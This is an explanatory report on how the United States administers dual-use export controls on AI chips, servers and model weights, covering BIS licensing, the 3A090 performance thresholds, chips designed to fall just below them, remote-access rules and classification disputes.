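# Administering dual-use export controls on AI technology with limited government resources

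## What export controls on AI technology require a government to do

Export controls are laws a government uses to decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave its territory, where they may go and who may have them. In AI, they apply mainly to the specialised chips that train and run models, the servers that hold those chips, and the machines that make the chips. Officials call items with both civilian and military uses "dual-use". The same chip, for example, can help a hospital read scans or an army pick targets. Governments rarely want to ban trade in dual-use items outright, because the sales help pay for the research that keeps their own industry ahead. Instead, they let most transactions through and examine the rest.

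To decide which transactions to stop, a government has to write a list of controlled items, determine which products it covers, set which destinations require a licence, review applications and investigate buyers. After export, it has to check whether the goods are at their declared location. Mistakes at one stage cause problems at later ones. A vague list leads to doubtful classifications, and if a licence goes to a front company, inspectors may find that the goods are missing.

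The United States is the best-documented case. In October 2022 its licensing agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Department of Commerce, imposed controls on advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking items, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The agency has revised the controls repeatedly since.

### The law and the agencies

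American export law consists of several statutes, including the Arms Export Control Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Fergusson and Kerr, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). The Export Control Reform Act covers dual-use items, but much of the system for administering the controls is older. Officials built it for a 1979 statute and kept it running under emergency powers after that statute lapsed (GAO, Congress's audit office, *Export Controls*, 2025).

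The Act, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), defines an item as dual-use if it has civilian applications and also has military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement applications, which is broader than the everyday meaning. An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" includes the information needed to develop, produce or use something, so a design file and a rack of servers are both items.

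Congress made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for running the system. The Secretary must keep a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end uses considered threats, require licences, monitor shipments, and create exceptions where warranted. BIS does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out companies' specific duties.

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy also review licence applications, and each separately recommends whether to approve an application, deny it or return it without action. Disagreements go up through an interagency dispute process, after which BIS records the final decision, according to GAO. Outside the EAR, State licenses weapons and defence services on the US Munitions List, and Energy controls technology for producing special nuclear materials, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

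This division of labour does not reliably show who makes policy. When BIS released a rule on remote access to AI chips in November 2026, its announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS 2026). Neither is one of the three departments that routinely review licences, and BIS still receives the enquiries and applications.

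### One shipment through each decision

Suppose a company in Texas agrees to sell 200 AI servers, each holding eight advanced chips, to a Malaysian-owned data-centre operator near Kuala Lumpur. The example is invented, but the rules are those in force in December 2026. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five questions for exporters: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

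The seller first establishes which agency has jurisdiction. Its servers are not on the munitions list and no other agency controls their export, so they are subject to the EAR. The seller then classifies them by finding their place on the control list, which sets out the items that need a licence for some or all destinations. Each entry on the American list has a classification number, or ECCN. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090, if they pass certain performance thresholds. If the servers matched no entry, they would fall into a residual class called EAR99, which needs no licence for most destinations. The seller may classify the servers itself or ask BIS, which must answer. A wrong classification does not excuse the seller from needing whatever licence the correct one requires.

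Destination comes next. For most entries the exporter finds the country on a chart, and an X in the relevant cell means that it needs a licence, an official permission for the particular transaction. For advanced AI items the regulations name the destinations separately. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, added Malaysia to them, together with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The stated ground is a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, the movement of an exported item to a user, place or use that nobody authorised. (The rule has "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones had AI, because of an executive order on terminology.)

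The sale therefore needs a licence unless a licence exception applies. A licence exception is a standing permission to export a listed item without an individual licence if set conditions are met. Even if no exception applies, the November rule contains a similar exclusion. If the buyer's ultimate parent were headquartered in the United States, the seller could ship to Malaysia without a licence and file reports instead.

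The remaining questions concern the buyer, and they arise even for goods on no control list. End-user controls restrict sales to particular parties, chiefly those on the Entity List. BIS uses this list to name foreign parties that it reasonably believes are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. End-use controls restrict what goods may be used for. The most relevant one for this sale is a new rule that requires a licence, whatever the destination, if the seller knows that the chips will go into a data centre supplying significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

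Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. If each chip in the order performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, its TPP is 16,000 and the 1,600 chips total 25.6 million. The operator would then reach the threshold by renting 750 of them, a little under half, to Chinese-owned customers. The seller therefore has to find out who will rent the servers and who owns the renters.

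The company then applies for a license, and BIS circulates the application to the reviewing departments. They start from a stated review policy, such as a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or, for the remote-access control, case-by-case review. BIS may make an end-use check before deciding, to confirm that the buyer is genuine, and another after delivery, to confirm that the servers are installed.

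US-origin items stay subject to the EAR wherever they are, so the rules still apply after the servers reach Malaysia. If the operator later sells forty of the servers to a firm in Thailand, the sale is a re-export, a shipment from one foreign country to another, and may need its own licence. If the servers stay in Malaysia but the user or the use changes, the law treats the change as an in-country transfer. For example, an operator that starts renting above the limit to Chinese-owned customers two years after delivery has to apply for a licence itself.

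The servers could still have come under the EAR if they had been built abroad. The EAR cover a foreign-made product if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few heavily restricted destinations. They can also cover it as the "direct product" of certain American technology. BIS recognises no minimum share for the remote-access control.

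An export can occur without a shipment. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, the Texas company makes a "deemed export" if it shows controlled technology or source code for the servers to a foreign engineer at its own office. The release counts as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Boston College's compliance guide, *Key Definitions*. A lawful permanent resident of the United States is not a foreign person for this purpose. No customs officer sees a deemed export, so the authority depends heavily on employers to recognise it and apply for a licence.

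### The Wassenaar Arrangement

If a manufacturer in another country could fill the Malaysian order without a licence, the Texas seller would lose the sale and the American control would achieve little. Congress recognised this problem in the Act, finding that multilateral controls are the most effective and that unilateral controls on widely available items generally work less well. The main forum for agreeing on dual-use controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has some forty participating states, including the United States, Japan, most of Europe and Russia, but not China. Participants agree by consensus on two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods and technologies. Each state then writes the lists into its own law and decides its own licence applications; the Arrangement has no licensing office and cannot overrule a national decision. A small authority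 can thus adopt a technical list that it could not have drafted alone. But any participant can block a change to the lists, so a government that wants new controls quickly acts by itself or with a few allies, as the United States did with its chip controls in 2022.

### What a state can control

AI export controls focus mainly on hardware for practical reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that distinguish computing power from data, algorithms and trained models. It is detectable, because large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of electricity; excludable, because a state can restrict access to advanced chips; and quantifiable, because engineers can count operations.

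Few companies design advanced chips, and a numerical threshold settles most questions about how to classify them. Chips are harder to control after the sale because they are small, valuable and easy to resell. Ansari argues that the controls assume abilities they do not provide: confirming end use after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping a barred buyer from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips.

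Servers are bulkier than chips and need power and cooling, so inspectors are more likely to find them. But they are harder to classify, because many firms assemble them in many configurations and a controlled chip can be inside a product whose main entry is elsewhere on the control list, such as an encryption device. BIS adds ".z" sub-entries to those other entries to cover such products.

The authority can hope to know nearly every buyer of chipmaking tools, since a handful of makers sell the most advanced machines to a handful of factories. The difficulty is diplomatic, because ASML, which makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography systems that print the finest circuits, is Dutch. American rules cover some foreign-made equipment however small its American content, but BIS exempts one class of machine if the country of first export has put it on its own control list. The exemption gives allied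 governments a reason to take over the work of licensing.

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour, are much harder to control. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reported. BIS never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and formally did so in November 2026, deleting 4E091, the entry for weights. The control would have been difficult to police anyway, because anyone who holds the weights can copy the file perfectly and send it abroad without passing through customs. A licence requirement would bind developers who apply for licences but do little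 to reveal a theft. Published software and information also generally fall outside the EAR.

With remote access, the hardware stays where it is and only its use crosses a border. BIS therefore attaches the control to the chips and to what the exporter or operator knows about their use. Officials then have to establish facts inside foreign companies. They need to know how much capacity each customer uses, who ultimately owns the customer, and whether two sites share work closely enough to count as one. They also need to know what the customer is running, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social-media user sees next. Operators that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence, so the first cases will arrive together.

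### Wider scope, more cases

Each time a government widens the scope of its controls, officials have more cases to classify, review and check. Adding Malaysia to the list of destinations took only a few words of regulation, but it meant that each sale of advanced servers to a Malaysian-owned data centre required an application, which four departments may review. Officials also have to investigate the buyer and may need to visit the site.

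According to the US Government Accountability Office, licence applications processed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rose by 53 percent between fiscal years 2013 and 2023, to 37,943. Yearly additions to the Entity List rose by 151 percent and end-use checks by 46 percent, while the number of licensing staff barely grew. Requests for formal classification fell by a third. AI was one of several causes of the increased workload; BIS also cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the firearms licensing it took over from the State Department. BIS cannot fund the extra work through licence application fees because the Export Control Reform Act forbids it to charge them.

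Exemptions reduce the number of applications but require additional checks. The November 2026 rule exempts American-owned buyers in the five added countries, computing below the TPP limit, and recommender systems, so someone has to establish who owns the buyer, how much capacity its customers use, and what their software does.

Loosening a control can also add work. A presumption of denial takes little work to administer, since it discourages applicants and leaves officials little to weigh. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced it with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and less advanced chips. Its conditions include a cap on shipments of each product to China and Macau, set at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States, and a requirement that the recipient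 screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. To enforce these conditions, officials need current sales figures from the manufacturer and a way to test a screening procedure inside a Chinese company.

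## Writing a control list for AI chips and models

The wording of the control list largely determines how much of this work officials have to do. If an entry gives a number that exporters can look up on a product's data sheet, most of them can classify their own goods without contacting the agency. If it uses a phrase like "advanced AI chip", they have to ask or guess. The American entry for AI chips, 3A090, relies on numbers. The drawback of numbers is that companies can design chips to fall just below the thresholds.

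### How an item gets on the list

The slowest American route is section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act. It requires an ongoing interagency search for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security but not covered by existing controls. Before adding one, officials must take public comment and consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect US research, and whether the control would work. The government then proposes the technology to the relevant multilateral group. If the group has not adopted it after three years, the responsible agency decides whether the United States should keep the control on its own. BIS opened the search in November 2018 by asking for comment on fourteen broad categories, including AI and machine learning.

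For AI chips, BIS instead created 3A090 through an interim final rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), a type of rule that can take effect before the public has commented on it. BIS consulted its technical advisory committees, which bring in industry experts, but did not wait for comments from anyone else. The 43 comments it later answered (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) included several complaints about haste. One commenter thought BIS had not been ready to explain its own rule. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components.

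A later case supports BIS on this point. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that plans to control high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used with AI processors, leaked nearly six months before the control took effect in December 2024. Huawei used the time to buy a year's supply. But acting quickly has a drawback too, and BIS had to rewrite 3A090 a year after creating it.

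Entries can also come from other governments. When the Wassenaar Arrangement changes its dual-use list, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) copies the change into the American list. BIS can also follow partner countries directly. Its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items to match controls that partner countries had already adopted.

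An agency with few staff needs a control list entry that exporters can apply using published specifications and that does not cover ordinary products. Designers should not be able to avoid the control with a cheap design change, and officials should be able to update the entry without rewriting it. These aims conflict. For example, a second parameter may close a gap, but it gives every exporter something else to measure.

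### The two measures in 3A090

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of these operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula doubles this rate because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. An exporter can therefore usually take the trillions of operations per second from the data sheet and multiply by the bit length to get the TPP. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

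The technical notes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) settle most of the remaining arguments about how to calculate a chip's performance. The exporter adds up all the processing units on the chip. If different bit lengths give different results, the exporter uses the highest. The speed is the highest the manufacturer claims in its literature, so nobody has to test the chip.

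The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by "applicable die area" in square millimetres. (A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits.) Without this measure, a company could avoid the control by splitting a processor with a TPP of 6,800 into four chips of 1,700 each, all far below 4,800, and letting the buyer reconnect them. If each of those chips occupies 250 square millimetres, its density is 6.8, and the entry covers it.

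A designer who wants to lower the density without losing performance has to use more silicon, which costs money. Adding cheap silicon to the package does not help, because only logic dies with non-planar transistors count, the three-dimensional designs chipmakers use at roughly the 16-nanometre generation and below.

In the February 2025 text, a chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any one of these four lines:

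| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A data-centre chip that falls under paragraph a needs an individual licence to go to China. If it falls under paragraph b, the exporter may be able to use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which involves telling BIS about the sale beforehand. A chip that meets none of the four lines needs no licence under this entry, although controls on the buyer or the end use may still apply.

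Chip designers would struggle to get below the density threshold in b.1, even though it looks low. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of advanced silicon to fall below 1.6, nearly twice the area of Nvidia's largest single dies.

To spare ordinary products, BIS exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. That condition on design and marketing is the only part of the test that cannot be calculated. The exemption covers most graphics cards and laptop processors. However, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of roughly 5,300 and so falls under the entry, though cards like it can qualify for the notification procedure.

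### A chip built to fit below the line

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fit below these thresholds. The Institute for Progress gives its speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 148 trillion at 16 bits. Both figures give a TPP of 2,368, slightly below the 2,400 at which b.1 begins. The die is about 814 square millimetres, the same size as that of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip when BIS wrote the thresholds. That makes the density about 2.9, below the 3.2 in b.2. The same performance from a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have brought the chip under b.2.

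The thresholds did make the H20 a much worse chip than the H100 for training large models, since it has only about 15 percent of the H100's TPP. But TPP measures arithmetic, and memory speed is often the limit during inference, when a finished model answers users. The model produces its answer one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. The H20 can move about 4,000 gigabytes a second to and from memory, against about 3,350 for the H100. The Institute for Progress puts the H20 about 20 percent ahead of the H100 at inference, which is close to the ratio between those two figures.

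Developers were also using inference to make models. They ran models to generate training data and to practise on problems, and newer models gave better answers when they used more computation on each problem. In April 2025 the Institute counted about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, ordered by three Chinese companies. It proposed two possible rule changes. BIS could control any data-centre chip packaged with memory that already needs a licence when sold separately, which would reuse an existing definition. Or it could add memory bandwidth as a third parameter, which would be easier to adjust later. BIS dealt with the immediate problem by letter that month.

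BIS adopted a memory-bandwidth limit in January 2026, but put it in its licence review policy rather than on the control list. Only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second qualify for the case-by-case review it opened for China that month. BIS did not explain the bandwidth figure in the rule. The most likely reason for a bandwidth limit is the experience with the H20, since a limit on TPP alone would let a designer keep TPP below 21,000 and add as much fast memory as the package could hold.

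The rule names the Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of eligible chips. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the MI325X about 2,615 trillion, so the sums come out as follows:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | about 4,000 | outside 3A090; BIS required a licence by letter from April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | about 4,800 | licence, case-by-case review |
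| AMD MI325X | 2,615 × 8 = about 20,900 | about 6,000 | licence, case-by-case review |
| Any chip over either limit | 21,000 or more | 6,500 or more | licence, presumption of denial |

The MI325X is under the TPP limit by less than half of one percent. BIS appears to have chosen the chips first and then set the limit to fit them. That makes the limit easy to explain to the two companies concerned, but it has no obvious connection to what a military user could do with a TPP of 21,000 that would be impossible with 20,900.

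The H200's treatment also depends on BIS's technical notes, which require TPP to be calculated from the lower, "dense" speed used above. Nvidia's headline figure for 8-bit speed is double that, at 3,958 trillion operations per second, because it counts operations that the chip can skip when the data contain enough zeros. With that figure, the TPP would be 31,664 and the H200 would face a presumption of denial.

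BIS also wrote its bandwidth rule so that manufacturers gain nothing by relabelling traffic. Any traffic between the chip and its memory that the manufacturer has not counted as interconnect (the links between chips) must count as memory bandwidth. Because applicants now have a reason to understate a chip's performance, an independent American laboratory must confirm the specifications before each shipment leaves.

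### How the measures have aged

BIS has been choosing and replacing measures of computing power for decades. In the 1990s it used Composite Theoretical Performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The national-security threshold for computers was 260 MTOPS until 1998, when BIS raised it to 2,000, and further increases followed.

By 2004 the formula itself had become a problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that the formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do very quickly for video and sound, and so overstated those processors' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. The formula also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and that mattered more for defence research.

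Officials considered simply counting processors, or including the bandwidth of memory and of the links between processors. They rejected all such alternatives because the terms were hard to define or the calculations needed even more confidential data from manufacturers.

The replacement was Adjusted Peak Performance, measured in weighted teraflops (WT). It counts only 64-bit arithmetic and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new threshold was 0.75 WT, so a vector machine needed a licence above roughly 0.83 trillion operations a second and an ordinary cluster above 2.5 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) picked this level partly because Chinese institutions had already built clusters from parts that anyone could buy. A single H100, at about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, would score around 10 WT, more than thirteen times that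 threshold. Governments have had to keep raising the threshold, as they did after the meeting covered in BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

The 2006 formula left out low-precision arithmetic as a distraction. AI then made that arithmetic worth controlling, because neural networks tolerate low precision, and TPP counts it in full. Bandwidth has also been a criterion at some times and not others. The 2022 version of 3A090 applied only if a chip had both a TPP-like score of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second.

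In March 2023 Nvidia announced the H800, a version of its H100 chip designed to comply with the export controls. It had slower connections than the H100 but the same processing speed. It needed no licence, even though its processing speed was more than three times the controlled level. It stayed on sale in China for nearly seven months, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them in under two months.

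The October 2023 rewrite dropped interconnect bandwidth as a parameter (National Law Review, 2023) and added performance density, which closed the gap that had kept the H800 outside the controls. On 9 November 2023, eight days before the new thresholds took effect, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a description of the H20, a chip that fell below them. The first thresholds for AI chips had lasted about a year, compared with more than a decade for the old computer formula.

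Updating also takes more work than changing one figure. By law, the President had to report to Congress 60 days before adjusting the level for a group of sensitive destinations. The change of formula took about two years, from the technical assessment in 2004 to the final rule in April 2006. When BIS reviewed its regulations that year, it found that it had repeatedly overlooked an old limit of 500 MTOPS, in a section on processing times, while raising the main threshold. Another entry still began at 6 MTOPS, about the performance of the 1985 Intel 386 processor.

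One remedy is to write future increases into the rule. BIS tried this for foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. A foundry may never see a data sheet, so BIS tells it to presume that any advanced processor it makes falls under 3A090.a. One way to rebut the presumption is by transistor count, which the foundry can estimate by multiplying the die area by the transistor density of its manufacturing process. The limit is 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, though the text gives no figure for 2028. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers in certain countries, but such a schedule still means the agency doesn't need a new rulemaking each time ordinary chips reach the limit.

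### Why model weights are harder to list

A model has no die to measure and no agreed figure for its performance, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its control on the computation used to train it. Entry 4E091, which BIS wrote in January 2025, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). That is roughly what 29,000 H200s can do in 100 days at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. BIS reasoned that a control below that level would achieve nothing, because such models were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered their own.

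Developers set a computing budget before they start training, so they know whether a model will exceed the control list's computing threshold. Others cannot easily tell, because a model's weights do not record how much computation was used to train it. An official who wanted to check would have to examine the developer's logs.

The larger problem is that training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. BIS defended using this proxy by citing a general consensus that more compute means better performance "given a fixed model architecture". But architectures and training methods keep changing, and BIS says in the same rule that developers of closed models have unpublished advances that get more capability out of the same resources.

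The Institute for Progress puts Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, at 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about one twenty-ninth of the threshold. The institute describes DeepSeek's V3, a model of similar size, as state of the art. The entry would not have covered either model anyway, because both developers published their weights, but it would not have covered a closed model built the same way either. BIS said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

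BIS exempted published weights because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. People adapt open models by training them further, so BIS also had to decide when an adapted version became a new model. It allowed additional training of up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

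Closed models less capable than the best published one were also exempt, since a thief would have no reason to steal them. This exemption would have raised the threshold automatically as open models improved, whereas the chip thresholds have no such adjustment. But to apply it, an exporter had to know how much computation it would take to match the leading open model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". Exporters could work this out themselves, rely on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS. The model threshold looked as simple as the chip threshold of 4,800, but it came to depend on the government continually assessing other people's models.

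Applications for most destinations faced a presumption of denial, while a group of low-risk countries got easier terms. BIS never enforced the entry, so there is no record of how often exporters and officials would have disagreed.

### Bright lines or broad entries

The main argument for numerical thresholds is that they reduce the agency's work. Thousands of exporters can apply a number themselves and reach the same answer, and an official can check it in minutes. When the language is broader, exporters either bring their questions to the agency or refuse lawful sales to be safe. Commenters on the 2022 rule said that smaller companies would refuse such sales.

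That version of the rule applied certain controls to "any other item" on the list that matched the performance of an AI chip or computer. One commenter estimated that companies would have to examine tens of millions of products, components and programs. BIS did not accept that only a handful of specialists could understand the rule, but in 2023 it replaced the phrase with named paragraphs in nine existing entries.

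The case for broad entries rests on the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia designed to fall below US export control thresholds. A company with good engineers and a large market will design chips to fit whatever threshold the government publishes, and the government then needs months to publish another. A control based on purpose is harder to design around, because changing the chip does not change what the customer wants it for.

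The H20 was subject to an end-use control. BIS requires a licence for many less powerful chips if they will go into a Chinese "supercomputer". It defines this as a system that provides at least 200 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) of 32-bit performance, or 100 of 64-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach 200 petaflops. To avoid building a supercomputer, the three Chinese buyers would have had to divide their order among at least 494 separate clusters.

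Even this calculation depends on the choice of specification. The Institute used the H20's speed in a reduced-precision format called TF32, which is 74 trillion operations a second. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the chip performs 44 trillion, so a supercomputer would take about 4,500 chips and the order would make just under 300 clusters. The conclusion is much the same, because three companies seem unlikely to build hundreds of small data centres when one large one works better. But the control depended on BIS reaching that conclusion, and the chips kept shipping until it did. By then about a million were already in China.

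Some uses do not fit on a list of items. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations. For the November 2026 control on such rentals, BIS therefore regulated the end use and borrowed TPP to set the limit, so the parties do not have to debate how much computing power is "significant".

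Thresholds are probably the better default for an office with few staff, with broad wording kept for rules that few companies will have to interpret. Only a handful of firms design data-centre AI chips. Requiring them to notify the agency before selling a new product just below the threshold would lead to a few dozen conversations a year, but requiring the same of every reseller of computer equipment would overwhelm the office. Paragraph b of 3A090 and its notification procedure already work roughly like this. The paragraph covers a band of chips, and in 2023 BIS set the bottom of that band at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with the H20's density. Nvidia produced the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, just below that limit.

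## Classifying a product and settling disputes over its classification

A performance threshold has no effect until someone applies it to a particular product, and in the United States the exporter normally does this. The steps follow a fixed order, starting with which law applies, because a mistake there makes every later answer useless.

The exporter first checks the US Munitions List. If an entry there describes the item, the State Department's rules apply instead of the dual-use rules. Otherwise the exporter checks BIS's control list, starting with the entries for less sensitive military items (the "600 series") and then moving to ordinary dual-use entries such as 3A090. An item that fits none of these entries is classified as EAR99.

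### Four ways to get an answer

| Route | Who decides | Time limit | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | The exporter | None | Nothing; officials can disagree later |
| Classification request | BIS | 14 calendar days | The list entry, assuming the EAR apply at all |
| Advisory opinion | BIS | 30 calendar days | How BIS reads the EAR, or whether a stated sale needs a licence or is likely to get one |
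| Commodity jurisdiction request | State, after consulting Defense and Commerce | No firm limit; after 45 days the applicant can ask for faster handling | Which agency's rules apply |

Exporters do most classification themselves, and BIS never sees it. In fiscal year 2023 the agency processed about one formal classification request for every ten licence applications, by GAO's counts, and many exports need no application. Self-classification saves officials a great deal of work, but errors tend to come out late, when customs holds a shipment or an investigator opens a file.

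A formal classification request to the Bureau of Industry and Security can cover at most six items. The applicant must attach technical specifications, recommend a classification and justify it against the parameters in the entry. An applicant who cannot decide must explain which ambiguity prevented a decision. The official therefore mostly checks the applicant's argument, which makes the Bureau's deadlines easier to meet than they look. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General provisions* (2024) confine formal answers to a set procedure, so an exporter cannot rely on what a licensing officer says over the phone.

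A company can hold a letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that assigns its sensor a dual-use code and still break munitions law by shipping it, because BIS assumes that the applicant has already settled which agency has jurisdiction. BIS (2010) wrote this into its regulations, covering both past and future classifications. Only a commodity jurisdiction determination from the State Department removes the risk. Some munitions entries depend on whether a defence department paid for the development, so the exporter may need to check old contracts as well as specifications.

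Advisory opinions cover more than the control list, but exporters cannot fully rely on them. BIS can say that it would probably grant a licence and later refuse it. A later rule can also weaken an opinion that has shaped an industry for years. BIS's 2009 opinion on renting out computing power stood for nearly 18 years before the November 2026 rule narrowed it. In other opinions, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Morrison Foerster says the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements, so operators may also end up in disputes over past conduct.

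An exporter who disagrees with a BIS classification can appeal within 45 days to the Under Secretary who runs the agency. An appeal of a State Department classification goes first to a Deputy Assistant Secretary, who has 30 days to reply, and then to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs. It is hard to challenge either department's decision in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, and the Arms Export Control Act bars judicial review of a decision to put an item on the munitions list. These limits spare a small office a lot of litigation, but they also mean that most mistakes stand unless the department that made them agrees to correct them.

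### Why companies ask less often

Classification requests fell from 5,577 in fiscal year 2013 to 3,700 in 2023, according to GAO. Commodity jurisdiction requests that BIS reviewed fell 84 percent, from 1,203 to 191. GAO does not explain either change.

For jurisdiction, the most likely cause is the reform of the munitions list, which began to take effect in October 2013, just after fiscal year 2013 ended. Many of the list's broad entries had covered any part made for a military system. Over the following years, the government replaced the broad entries with lists of named items and moved much of the rest to the 600 series. A company that made a bracket for a military aircraft had good reason to ask State about it under the old wording, but could usually find the answer by reading the new list. The figure for the starting year may also be unusually high, because companies knew the change was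 coming and wanted rulings first.

The same reform should have increased classification requests, so it cannot explain why they fell by almost 1,900. BIS took over many parts it had not handled before, and exporters had to interpret a new definition of "specially designed." In March 2020, BIS also took over certain firearms.

Changes to the encryption rules may explain some of the ten-year decline in classification requests. Exporters of certain encryption products must file a classification request before they can use the relevant licence exception, so the number of requests depends directly on how many products this requirement covers. BIS relaxed the requirement for some mass-market products in 2021, but GAO's table does not count encryption requests separately, so the size of the effect is unknown. Clearer control list entries may also have reduced requests, though the AI chip thresholds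 came too late to explain much of the decline.

Some of the work may have moved to "licensing determinations", in which BIS decides whether a particular transaction required a licence. GAO's count of these rose from 2,222 in 2013 to 3,411 in 2023. An official normally has to classify the item to make a determination, whoever asks for it. Classifications and licensing determinations together fell by only 9 percent, from 7,799 to 7,111. GAO warns that none of these counts measure how long a case takes or how many staff it needs. An official can probably classify a bolt much faster than a processor whose specifications are confidential, so it would be a mistake to cut classification staff by a third because of the headline figure.

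### Where AI hardware causes arguments

The phrase "designed or marketed" for data centres produces the most obvious disputes, because a chip with a TPP below 4,800 is not covered by 3A090 if it is neither (see the previous section). Evidence of design is hard to change after the fact, since it lies in the cooling, connectors and power supply the chip requires. But a company can quickly rewrite a brochure, and a reseller can advertise racks of a chip that its maker sells for laptops. Officials deciding such a case should therefore ask for launch documents and a breakdown of sales by type of customer rather than rely on the current website.

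Servers raise a different problem because their classification depends on a component. A computer that contains a 3A090.a chip falls under 4A090 whatever its other parts are, and the assembler usually has to rely on the chipmaker's classification. This works well for well-known chips, but less well when the assembler buys an obscure accelerator from a distributor who may not know its die area.

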